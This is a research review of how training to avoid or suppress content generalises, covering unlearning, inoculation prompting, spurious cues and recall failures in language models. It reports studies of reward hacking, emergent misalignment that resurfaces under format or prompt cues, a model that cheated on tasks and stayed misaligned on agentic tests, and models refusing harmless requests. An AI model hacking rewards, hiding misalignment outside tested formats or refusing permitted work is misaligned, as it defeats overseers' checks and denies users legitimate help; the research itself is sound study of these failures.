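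Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, put invented file paths that looked like private information into human-preference data and used it to train Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. In this method, the preference data trains a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's responses. The language model rarely reproduced the data. In a comparison on models from the Gemma family, a close relative of DPO that trains directly on the preference data led to more memorisation. This suggests that language models memorise less of the preference data when it influences them only through a reward model. But Pappu and colleagues tested for memorisation only on positively labelled examples, so their result does not show what happens to penalised text.

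Gradient ascent carries a different risk when the model doesn't know the content, because it can do more damage to what the model does know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model some facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget five known facts about each. After 60 steps, the average probability of correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the forget set also contained five facts per author that the model had never seen, the average fell to 0.412.

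The larger forget set may account for part of the difference, but Kim and colleagues also found that the gradients from unseen facts overlapped far more with the gradients from the retain set. This makes sense because the model has no specific memory of an unseen answer for the penalty to weaken, so it weakens the general abilities that make the answer's words likely. Kim and colleagues conclude that penalising unseen facts only damages the model and erases nothing. They did not test whether the model also learned the facts from the penalty, a possibility that Roger's experiment raises.

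### A possible circuit

To show how a network could use a penalised password, Roger sketches a circuit with two parts. One part recognises the beginning of a memorised password and identifies the next token. The other reads the prefix and determines whether that token should become less or more likely. In simplified form, the circuit changes the logit of token i by

Δzᵢ = s(prefix) × mᵢ(earlier tokens)

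where mᵢ is large if i is the next token of a memorised password and zero otherwise, and s is −1 after "regular" and +1 after "reverse". DPO in the second phase would build the memory m. Training on the useful-negative passwords in the third phase would then only have to flip the sign of s, and the flip would apply to every password in the memory.

This circuit would produce a much larger effect than Roger found. In the earlier example of an evenly spread penalty, each correct token ends up with a probability of 1.1%, so its logit is about 1.28 below the others. With the sign flipped, the logit would be about 1.28 above them and the probability would be 12.6%. The held-out passwords reached only 4.3%.

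Roger later said that he would not bet on a mechanism this precise, because such a circuit would generalise perfectly to the held-out passwords, and the real network clearly didn't. The prefix gives the network a signal that differs between "regular" and "reverse", but a component that multiplies this signal by the memory probably doesn't exist in such a clean form. Roger tentatively suggests leakage instead, meaning that training on useful-negative passwords slightly changes nearby parts of the network's internal representation. He also thinks that 16-token passwords would make any such memory hard to find, and suggests that researchers looking for it use passwords of one or two tokens from a much larger set.

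The model may also have stored too little of each password for any circuit to recover it. If it met the DPO objective by making only one early token of each password very unlikely, flipping the sign would raise that token's probability and leave the other tokens at chance.

### Out-of-context meta-learning

The closest precedent for the password experiment is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), which studies whether models learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first called the effect out-of-context meta-learning and later renamed it implicit meta-learning. "Out of context" means the model uses information from its training data that isn't in the prompt. Roger had read an early version of the paper before designing the password experiment and thinks it probably influenced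 the design.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with tag A agreed with the answers, and those with tag B contradicted them.

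In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without questions or answers. The definitions were all true, and the model learned to predict them about equally well whether they carried tag A or tag B. But it later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried tag A, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the tags differently. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew with model size.

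In both experiments, a model learns from one set of examples how to treat another set on which it had no such training, but the order of training differs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned which tag marked reliable definitions before it was trained on the new ones, so the tag could have affected what it stored. Roger's model stored the held-out passwords first and only later learned how to treat penalised passwords after "reverse", so the effect must come mainly from how the model used information it already had.

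Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider both types of explanation. The first is that the initial training stage changes the weights so that training on a definition with tag A also improves the answers to related questions. They found that the gradients of definitions and related questions were more closely aligned for tag A than for tag B, which supports this explanation. The second is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve only those with tag A. This would fit the password experiment better, but the evidence for it is weaker. In their standard set-up, the researchers couldn't tell from the model's activations which tag an alias's definition had carried. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same effect as an inference, in which the model infers from its training data that a source is reliable and gives that source's later statements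 more weight.

The effect disappeared when the name came before the alias in the definitions. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a third tag that it had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result.

A rule tied to a cue in the prompt can carry over much more strongly when the model doesn't have to recall anything. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact inside a special tag as true, then tested it on facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the tag was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The password model had 2,432 examples of its rule, so it may have found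 learning what the prefix meant easier than recovering the held-out passwords from its weights. The comparison is loose, since Qwen3-8B is also about 50 times as large as the password model.

### Text labelled undesirable or false

A developer can also label text as bad and train the model to predict it anyway. This training makes the text more likely, and the developer relies on the label to keep the model from using it elsewhere. Decision transformers, for example, learn to predict sequences of actions labelled with a reward, and the user asks for a high reward. Roger points out that content from low-reward sequences could leak into high-reward ones if the model is too weak to use the label properly. In the password experiment, by contrast, leakage requires a model capable enough to apply what it learned about "reverse" to other passwords.

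Some developers want the model to learn from labelled text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning token at random places in unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the model forms distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe text. When the model later generates text, the developer can steer it away from continuations that are likely to lead to the token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes adding toxic Reddit posts to the last four billion tokens of a model's pretraining and trying to teach it to recognise such text without training it to write any. Both methods aim to suppress unwanted text in the model's output while deliberately leaving knowledge of that text in the weights.

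Labelling a statement as false often doesn't stop a model from absorbing it. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, the model answered questions about aliases with false definitions slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition. It had partly absorbed the false definitions, although the answers in its training data contradicted them. The researchers also tried "is" and "is not" as tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

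Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested explicit warnings on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They added a notice to the top of every document saying that someone had inserted it "to make them believe something false". Some versions of the notice also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

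The apparent authority of a source made little difference either. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all, the model absorbed the claims about equally well. This doesn't contradict the results on implicit meta-learning, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of examples in which a tag predicted whether a definition was useful, while Slocum and colleagues' training included nothing to teach the model that claims under a warning led to wrong answers.

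One kind of label did work. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if the facts were true, even the plausible ones. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Part of the explanation may simply be that the model could read the facts in the instruction and did not need to store them. This can't be the full explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false claims and did not have this effect. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents than in conversations, so the model's later use of the content depended on the form of the training examples as well as on the label.

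## Why avoidance may apply only to prompts like those in training

Avoidance training minimises average loss over prompts the developer chose, but users later write their own. How the model responds to those depends on which features of the training prompts it learned to associate with avoidance, and there are usually many candidates. For example, if a developer penalises Oskeld's code only after direct questions, the penalised prompts share a topic, and may also share a question mark, an opening word such as "What", and the markers that chat software puts around a user's message. A model can reach a low loss by tying avoidance to any of these features or a mixture of them.

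### Two rules that fit the same data

The following example is an illustration and much simpler than a real network. Let f = 1 if a prompt has the format used in training, here a direct question, and let t = 1 if it is about the sensitive topic, Oskeld's locker code. All the penalised prompts have f = t = 1, and all the retained prompts have f = t = 0. Suppose the model decides whether to avoid its usual answer by one of two rules, each of which gives a probability of avoidance:

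format rule: σ(8f − 4)

topic rule: σ(8t − 4)

As in the DPO loss, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Prompt | f | t | Format rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised in training | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| Retained in training | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitive topic, new format | 0 | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| Other topic, training format | 1 | 0 | 98% | 2% |

Both rules have a loss of −log 0.98, or about 0.020, on the training prompts, so more prompts of the same two kinds would not favour either rule. But a model with the format rule would almost always give the code after the unfinished sentence about Marta's locker, while a model with the topic rule would almost never give it.

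Retained examples with f = 1 and t = 0 would distinguish the topic rule from the format rule. One such example is a direct question about when Oskeld's school opened, which the model should answer as before. Under the topic rule, the model gives the normal answer with a probability of 98%, for a loss of 0.018. Under the format rule, the probability is only 2% and the loss is 4.02. If a tenth of the training prompts were of this kind, the format rule's average loss would be about 0.42, and training would push the model away from it.

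A model could still learn to avoid the code only when both features are present, for example with the rule σ(8f + 8t − 12). This rule fits the penalised prompts and both kinds of retained prompt, but gives only a 2% probability of avoidance when the topic appears in a new format. A retain-set term alone can't exclude this rule, so the developer needs penalised prompts with f = 0 and t = 1, which ask about the code in other ways during training.

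A model may also learn something between the rules. In a simple classifier with one weight per feature, the weights on f and t receive identical gradients because f and t are equal on every original training prompt. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and training could end at σ(4f + 4t − 4), which avoids the code half the time in a new format. Language models are less likely to weight the features equally, since some are easier for them to detect, but their avoidance often carries over only partly.

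An average over ordinary use can hide the problem. If 95% of later questions about the code have the training format, a model with the format rule avoids the code about 93% of the time. But someone who wants the code can choose the other format every time.

Unlearning experiments show the kind of damage we would expect if models learned to avoid a prompt format. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that earlier work found unlearning affects neighbouring questions most when they have the same syntax as the questions being unlearned. For example, a model that unlearns when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born may become worse at answering when Donald Trump was born. Avoiding only the topic of Varchi would not affect the question about Trump. The damage might also come from weights that the two questions share, without any rule about syntax.

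### Cues that models pick up by accident

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with a mixture of datasets, each made to teach a particular behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely specify where it should stop. The model may then link the behaviour to formatting or phrasing that happens to be common in one dataset. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers traced several such failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in that data.

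Changing the loss does not reliably solve the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a related preference method, on data with misleading cues. Raising the level of these cues from 10% to 90% often, but not always, made the models perform worse, and no method was best on every task.

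A prompt's format can affect a model's behaviour even when the training has nothing to do with format. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, tends to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned.

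A topic can act as a cue in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions or to the question about a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

These experiments mixed good and bad examples, so the bad ones kept strengthening the link between the cue and the bad behavior. Corrective training carried over much better to prompts with the cue when it came after the bad examples. When the researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. This was still about ten times the rate without the format, but far below the 25% after training on a mix containing 90% insecure code.

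Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which corrective training carried over less well. Researchers working with Anthropic's production training environments had a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks and become more broadly misaligned. They trained it with human feedback on chat-like prompts, and its misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. Chat was the training format here, and agentic work was the new format, as in the two-feature example.

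The chat template can be a cue too. Many templates have a place for a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer puts before the conversation, for example to forbid reciting song lyrics. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a model can link behaviour to the markers around the system prompt. Varying the prompt's wording in training doesn't prevent this, because the markers stay the same. If a tester leaves out the system prompt, the markers disappear and the trained behaviour may weaken.

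Refusal training has the same difficulty. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples, and the model must work out from them what makes a request harmful. If it relies partly on vocabulary or tone, it will refuse some harmless requests and may answer harmful ones that look different from the examples. Murray and colleagues found clear cases of harmless requests being refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary programming function, apparently because its name and description contained financial terms such as "voucher" and "invoice". The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that trigger unwarranted refusals. Four of seven models refused all 75 of the final prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 1%. The problem therefore varies greatly between models, even from the same developer, but these figures don't measure how often the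 models refuse harmless requests in normal use, because the search kept the prompts that worked best.

### Quality labels

Developers can choose the cue themselves and add it to the training data. An early large test of this idea in pretraining was by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a classifier to score each sentence in the training text for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" label before it. They then trained the model to predict labels and text together, with the loss

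L = −log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ its label. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" label first.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model's output and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, for the output of the model trained with labels. The labels also helped against prompts that an automated search chose to provoke bad text. Training on unlabelled text first and adding labels only in the last part of training worked much less well.

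Korbak and colleagues kept the toxic text in the training data because removing it can make a model less capable. They put a label before each sentence to mark it as good or bad, so the boundary is explicit, unlike in the fish recipes. Because their method suppresses toxic text instead of removing it from the data, the user's protection depends on the label at the start of the prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

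Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary instruction in place of a label. When training responses teach something useful along with something unwanted, the developer adds to each prompt an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The developer then deploys the model without this instruction. The method is useful evidence about distribution shift because the developer deliberately makes the training prompts different from later ones and relies on the unwanted behaviour not carrying over. It isn't avoidance training, however, since it makes the unwanted responses more likely after the training prompts.

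In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that passed one visible test by returning the expected value, without solving the problem. One inoculation prompt asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. Under ordinary prompts, the inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training, although every training solution was a hack. The researchers think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

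Four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much less well, so the result doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. Wichers and colleagues had similar success in three other settings, where the unwanted behaviours were agreeing with a user's wrong answer, writing toxic replies and relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the experiment on agreement, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it far less effective.

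Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in a concurrent paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, that the method can separate two behaviours that always occur together in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the model answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. When they instead trained a model with an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

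*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that, in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Inoculation works less well when the model has to replace the unwanted behaviour with a desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. As with gradient ascent, making one response less likely doesn't determine what replaces it.

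Simple instructions also failed in a later experiment with subtler reward hacks, where the training solutions looked like honest but lazy attempts with extra code to make particular tests pass. Asking for reward hacking in the prompt did little to stop the model's broader misalignment, even when the request was paraphrased for every example. The only prompt that worked was a version of the long one used to generate the training data, including a sample solution. The short requests may have failed because they didn't describe the hacks well enough for the model to recognize them as what was requested. A developer with only a general idea of what is wrong with the data couldn't write a prompt as detailed as the one that worked.

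General instructions do seem to work in some reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production environments, and say the company has begun using the method to train Claude. Mallen, who worked on the experiments with Wichers, suggests the difference may depend on who writes the responses. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes them itself in response to the inoculation prompt, so the prompt already accounts for any hacks that appear. In ordinary fine-tuning, the responses come from elsewhere, and a general prompt may only slightly raise the probability the model assigns to them.

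### Learning less, or learning it only for one prompt

Inoculation might work because the instruction already makes the model behave badly, so the training responses contain little that is new to it and its weights need not change much. Alternatively, the model might learn the bad behaviour but link it to the instruction. A simple formula from Wichers and colleagues can be used to distinguish these explanations.

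Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a behaviour in context C. M₀ is the model before training and M₁ the model trained with the inoculation prompt. C₀ is an ordinary prompt, Cₛ is one with the inoculation prompt added, and T* is the level of the behaviour in the training responses. If training brings the behaviour to T* in context Cₛ, then

T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k[T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

The expression in brackets is how much the model still has to learn under the inoculation prompt. The factor k is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

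Suppose every training solution is a hack, so that T* is 100%, and the untrained model hacks 5% of the time under ordinary prompts. If an instruction to hack raises this to 80%, the model has only 20 percentage points left to learn. Even if everything carries over (k = 1), it will hack 25% of the time under ordinary prompts after training. If the added instruction is instead irrelevant and leaves the rate at 5%, the model has 95 points to learn. If only a fifth of that change carries over (k = 0.2), it will hack 24% of the time under ordinary prompts. A tester who used only ordinary prompts could hardly tell these two models apart.

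Several results favour the explanation that the model learns less. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculation prompts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, they measured changes in eight traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and k was usually close to 1. Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate one invented persona with capital letters and another with Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked for inoculation only after the model had learned the association.

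Riché and Warncke provide the best evidence for a low k. They repeated experiments from both papers with irrelevant training prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. These prompts did not elicit the behaviour before training, so the model had as much to learn as it would have without them. Yet in most of the seven set-ups, training with at least one irrelevant prompt made some trained behaviour weaker when the researchers removed the prompt. This effect, which they call conditionalization, was strong in one set-up and moderate in several others. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, behaviour carried over better after training with irrelevant prompts.

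The same researchers replaced a single inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that its exact wording could not serve as a cue. The useful behaviour usually became stronger under ordinary prompts, but in most set-ups the unwanted behaviour returned too. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of why inoculation prompting works, though they can't say how much. Each data point comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

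One result doesn't fully fit either explanation. Wichers and colleagues note that some prompts prevented Qwen2-7B from learning to hack even though they had not made the original model hack. By the formula, these prompts left the model as much to learn as the unrelated instructions did, so they must have worked by lowering k. That means k depends on what a prompt means as well as on whether it is present. The model may have linked hacking more easily to an instruction about tests than to one about C#.

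### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

If a model has linked a behaviour to a prompt, using that prompt again should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with training data that included 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a question had the format used in training. They trained ten other models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the training prompt.

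Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it brought the persona back. Testing a model with a few reworded prompts could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the training run and the inoculation prompt.

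Any obedient model may behave badly when an inoculation prompt asks for it, so these tests need a comparison with models that did not have the same training. Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. Harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced misaligned answers in these models but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The insecure-code models were therefore not just obeying a new instruction when the bad behaviour returned.

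A cue may depend more on particular words than on their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained with system prompts that contained a newly invented token. Their misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that used the word "quarantine". Prompts that negated the training instruction also often raised misalignment, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

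Similarity to training in a model's activations seems to predict its behavior better than similarity in the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on several sets of bad advice with a fixed inoculation prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For many other system prompts, the researchers compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the match, the more misaligned the answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation with similarity of the prompts' text was 0.67.

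The difference was greater in models trained to write in capitals, where activations gave correlations of about 0.9 and the text of the prompts gave slightly negative ones. Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation, which probably overstates how well their method works. They also did not show that the similar activations cause the behaviour to return. Still, their results suggest why it is hard to identify the prompts "like those in training" by reading them, since two prompts that look unrelated to a person may produce similar activations.

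Some changes to training weaken the link. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they repeated that prompt after training, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may help because it gives a harmless explanation for each false answer, for example that the user asked for one.

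A developer can also add examples that mark the boundary more exactly, as in the two-feature illustration. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for training examples that show the unwanted behaviour. It gives the clean examples other prompts, which are neutral, unrelated, or the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Training then pairs good behaviour with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, which narrows the set of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour.

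Anyone can type an inoculation prompt written in English, so Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead use a new token as the prompt and remove that token before releasing the model. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for harassment and for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. They conclude from the model's activations that the method leaves the harmful behaviour in the model but makes it accessible only through inputs that users can't enter.

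## Why recall depends on wording even when nothing is suppressed

A language model can store a fact and still fail to give it, even if nobody has trained it to avoid anything. Researchers call this a recall failure, and it complicates tests of avoidance training. When a model can't answer a reworded question about Oskeld's code, training may have erased or suppressed the code, or the model may never have been able to recall it from that wording.

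### One set of facts, eight prompts

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from learning which prompts can retrieve it. They made up 2,000 country–capital pairs, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They then trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

In the first stage, both copies learned the same 1,000 pairs. For one copy, the pairs appeared only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." For the other, they appeared in five forms: the statement, a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, which appeared only as statements, about eleven times each. The researchers then tested both copies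 on 300 of these newer pairs with eight prompts. The table shows how often each copy gave the right capital, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (used in training) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
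| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the facts, since both gave almost every capital after the wording used in training. But the statement-only copy gave none after the list-style prompt in the bottom row, and four times as much training on the statements didn't change that. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B showed nearly the same gap, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts after training on statements alone.

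The five-form copy's success with the list prompt is less surprising given that the prompt differs only by a dash from the labelled entries in the copy's first training stage. The copy still failed about four times in five on the two prompts that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier forms.

What this copy learned in the first stage did not depend on the facts. Average accuracy on the list prompt and "The capital of X:" was 94.4% when the first stage used currencies and 98.5% when it used capitals. Even a first stage in which every capital was wrong raised that average from 1.2% to 68.1%.

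The last few words of the prompt mattered most. For the statement-only copy, replacing the colon at the end of the list prompt with "is" raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Across sixteen prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance, average accuracy was 2% when only the last token matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made almost no difference.

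### The context state

Jang, Kim and Lee traced this effect to what they call the context state, the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. Each layer has its own context state, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's.

To test the context state's role, they ran the statement-only copy on the statement prompt "The capital of X is" and saved that state at layer 4 of 24. They then ran the model on the list prompt "- Capital of X:" and replaced its state with the saved one. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list prompt's state into the statement prompt cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random vector of the same size into the list prompt did not improve accuracy.

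Inserting a state saved from a prompt about a different country's capital restored accuracy to 95.1%, and inserting one from a prompt about a currency restored it to 94.6%. The inserted state therefore did not supply the answer, and the model must have found the right capital using its own weights and the country's name in the list prompt.

Swapping the context state is partly another way of changing the last token. Before the first layer, the state represents only that token, so swapping it is the same as replacing the colon with "is". Even at layer 4, a state from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, restored accuracy to 73.4%. By layer 6 this state restored only about 2%, while states from prompts about countries still restored 70% to 78%, so the useful state then depended on more than the last token.

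Most of the effect comes from a single direction in the space of activations. The researchers calculated it from prompts that mention neither capitals nor currencies:

d = average over countries c of [h("The value of c is") − h("The value of c:")]

where h is the context state at layer 4. When they scaled d and added it to the list prompt's state, accuracy rose from 0% to 92.1%. When they instead removed this direction from a vector that had restored recall, accuracy fell to 1.0%. A direction calculated in the same way for people's birth years worked almost as well for capitals.

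If one direction largely controls retrieval, a model can lose access to hundreds of facts at once while the weights that hold each fact stay the same. Avoidance training could cause this by shifting the context state that follows the penalised prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee did not penalise anything, so their experiment shows only that this is possible in a small model, not whether it happens inside models that have had avoidance training.

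Qwen2.5-1.5B depended less on the direction. Adding the direction raised accuracy on the list prompt from 60.3% to 99.3%, but a restoring vector that excluded it still raised accuracy to 94.4%. The reverse swap left accuracy on the statement prompt at 55.0%. The model had apparently learned other ways to use the same facts during pretraining, which would make the facts harder to block with a single change.

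The context state also matters while a model is learning. In another experiment, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the context state towards those of other request forms during the second stage. They then tested the model without any intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after random shifts. The prompts that can retrieve a fact therefore depend partly on the model's internal state when it learned the fact, so a developer can't identify those prompts from the training text alone.

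### Earlier evidence: reversed questions and memorised biographies

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found large recall failures after fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They gave each fact in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest model gave the description from the name 50.0% of the time but never gave the name from the description. When the description came first, it gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 0.1% of the time.

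In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Even with access to the probabilities, a tester who asked only reversed questions would have found no difference between this model and a reference model never trained on the facts. Models can reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the difficulty was not with the logic.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They noted that GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have lowered its score. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap, so avoidance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

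In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a model can recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person and a fixed order of sentences, a model memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

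They then trained simple classifiers to predict each person's details from the model's activations. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier using the activation just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. Using the activation just before the biography mentioned the employer, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the name, so a question containing only the name was not enough for it to recall the employer. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly every detail just after the name.

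Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. This resembles the transfer in Jang, Kim and Lee's first stage, where practice on some facts made others easier to retrieve.

The paraphrases in Berglund and colleagues' experiment did not help models answer reversed questions. Those paraphrases all kept the name and the detail in the same order, and Allen-Zhu and Li's questions always started from the person's name. Different wordings can strengthen the link from a name to a detail without creating a link from the detail to the name.

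If the only source for Oskeld's code in a model's training data were one school newsletter, the model might complete the newsletter's text with 4719 but fail every direct question about the code. An unlearning test made up of such questions would give the model a perfect score before any avoidance training.

### What later work changed

The reversal curse now seems to result from the order of training text rather than a fixed limit of language models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders are almost equally accurate in both directions. It attributes the curse to word order and rules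 out a failure to understand inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".

A model may be able to answer reversed questions without seeing the reversed facts in training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is related to whom, but adding them raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. So even if the training data give a fact in only one order, a developer can't assume that the model is unable to answer the reversed question.

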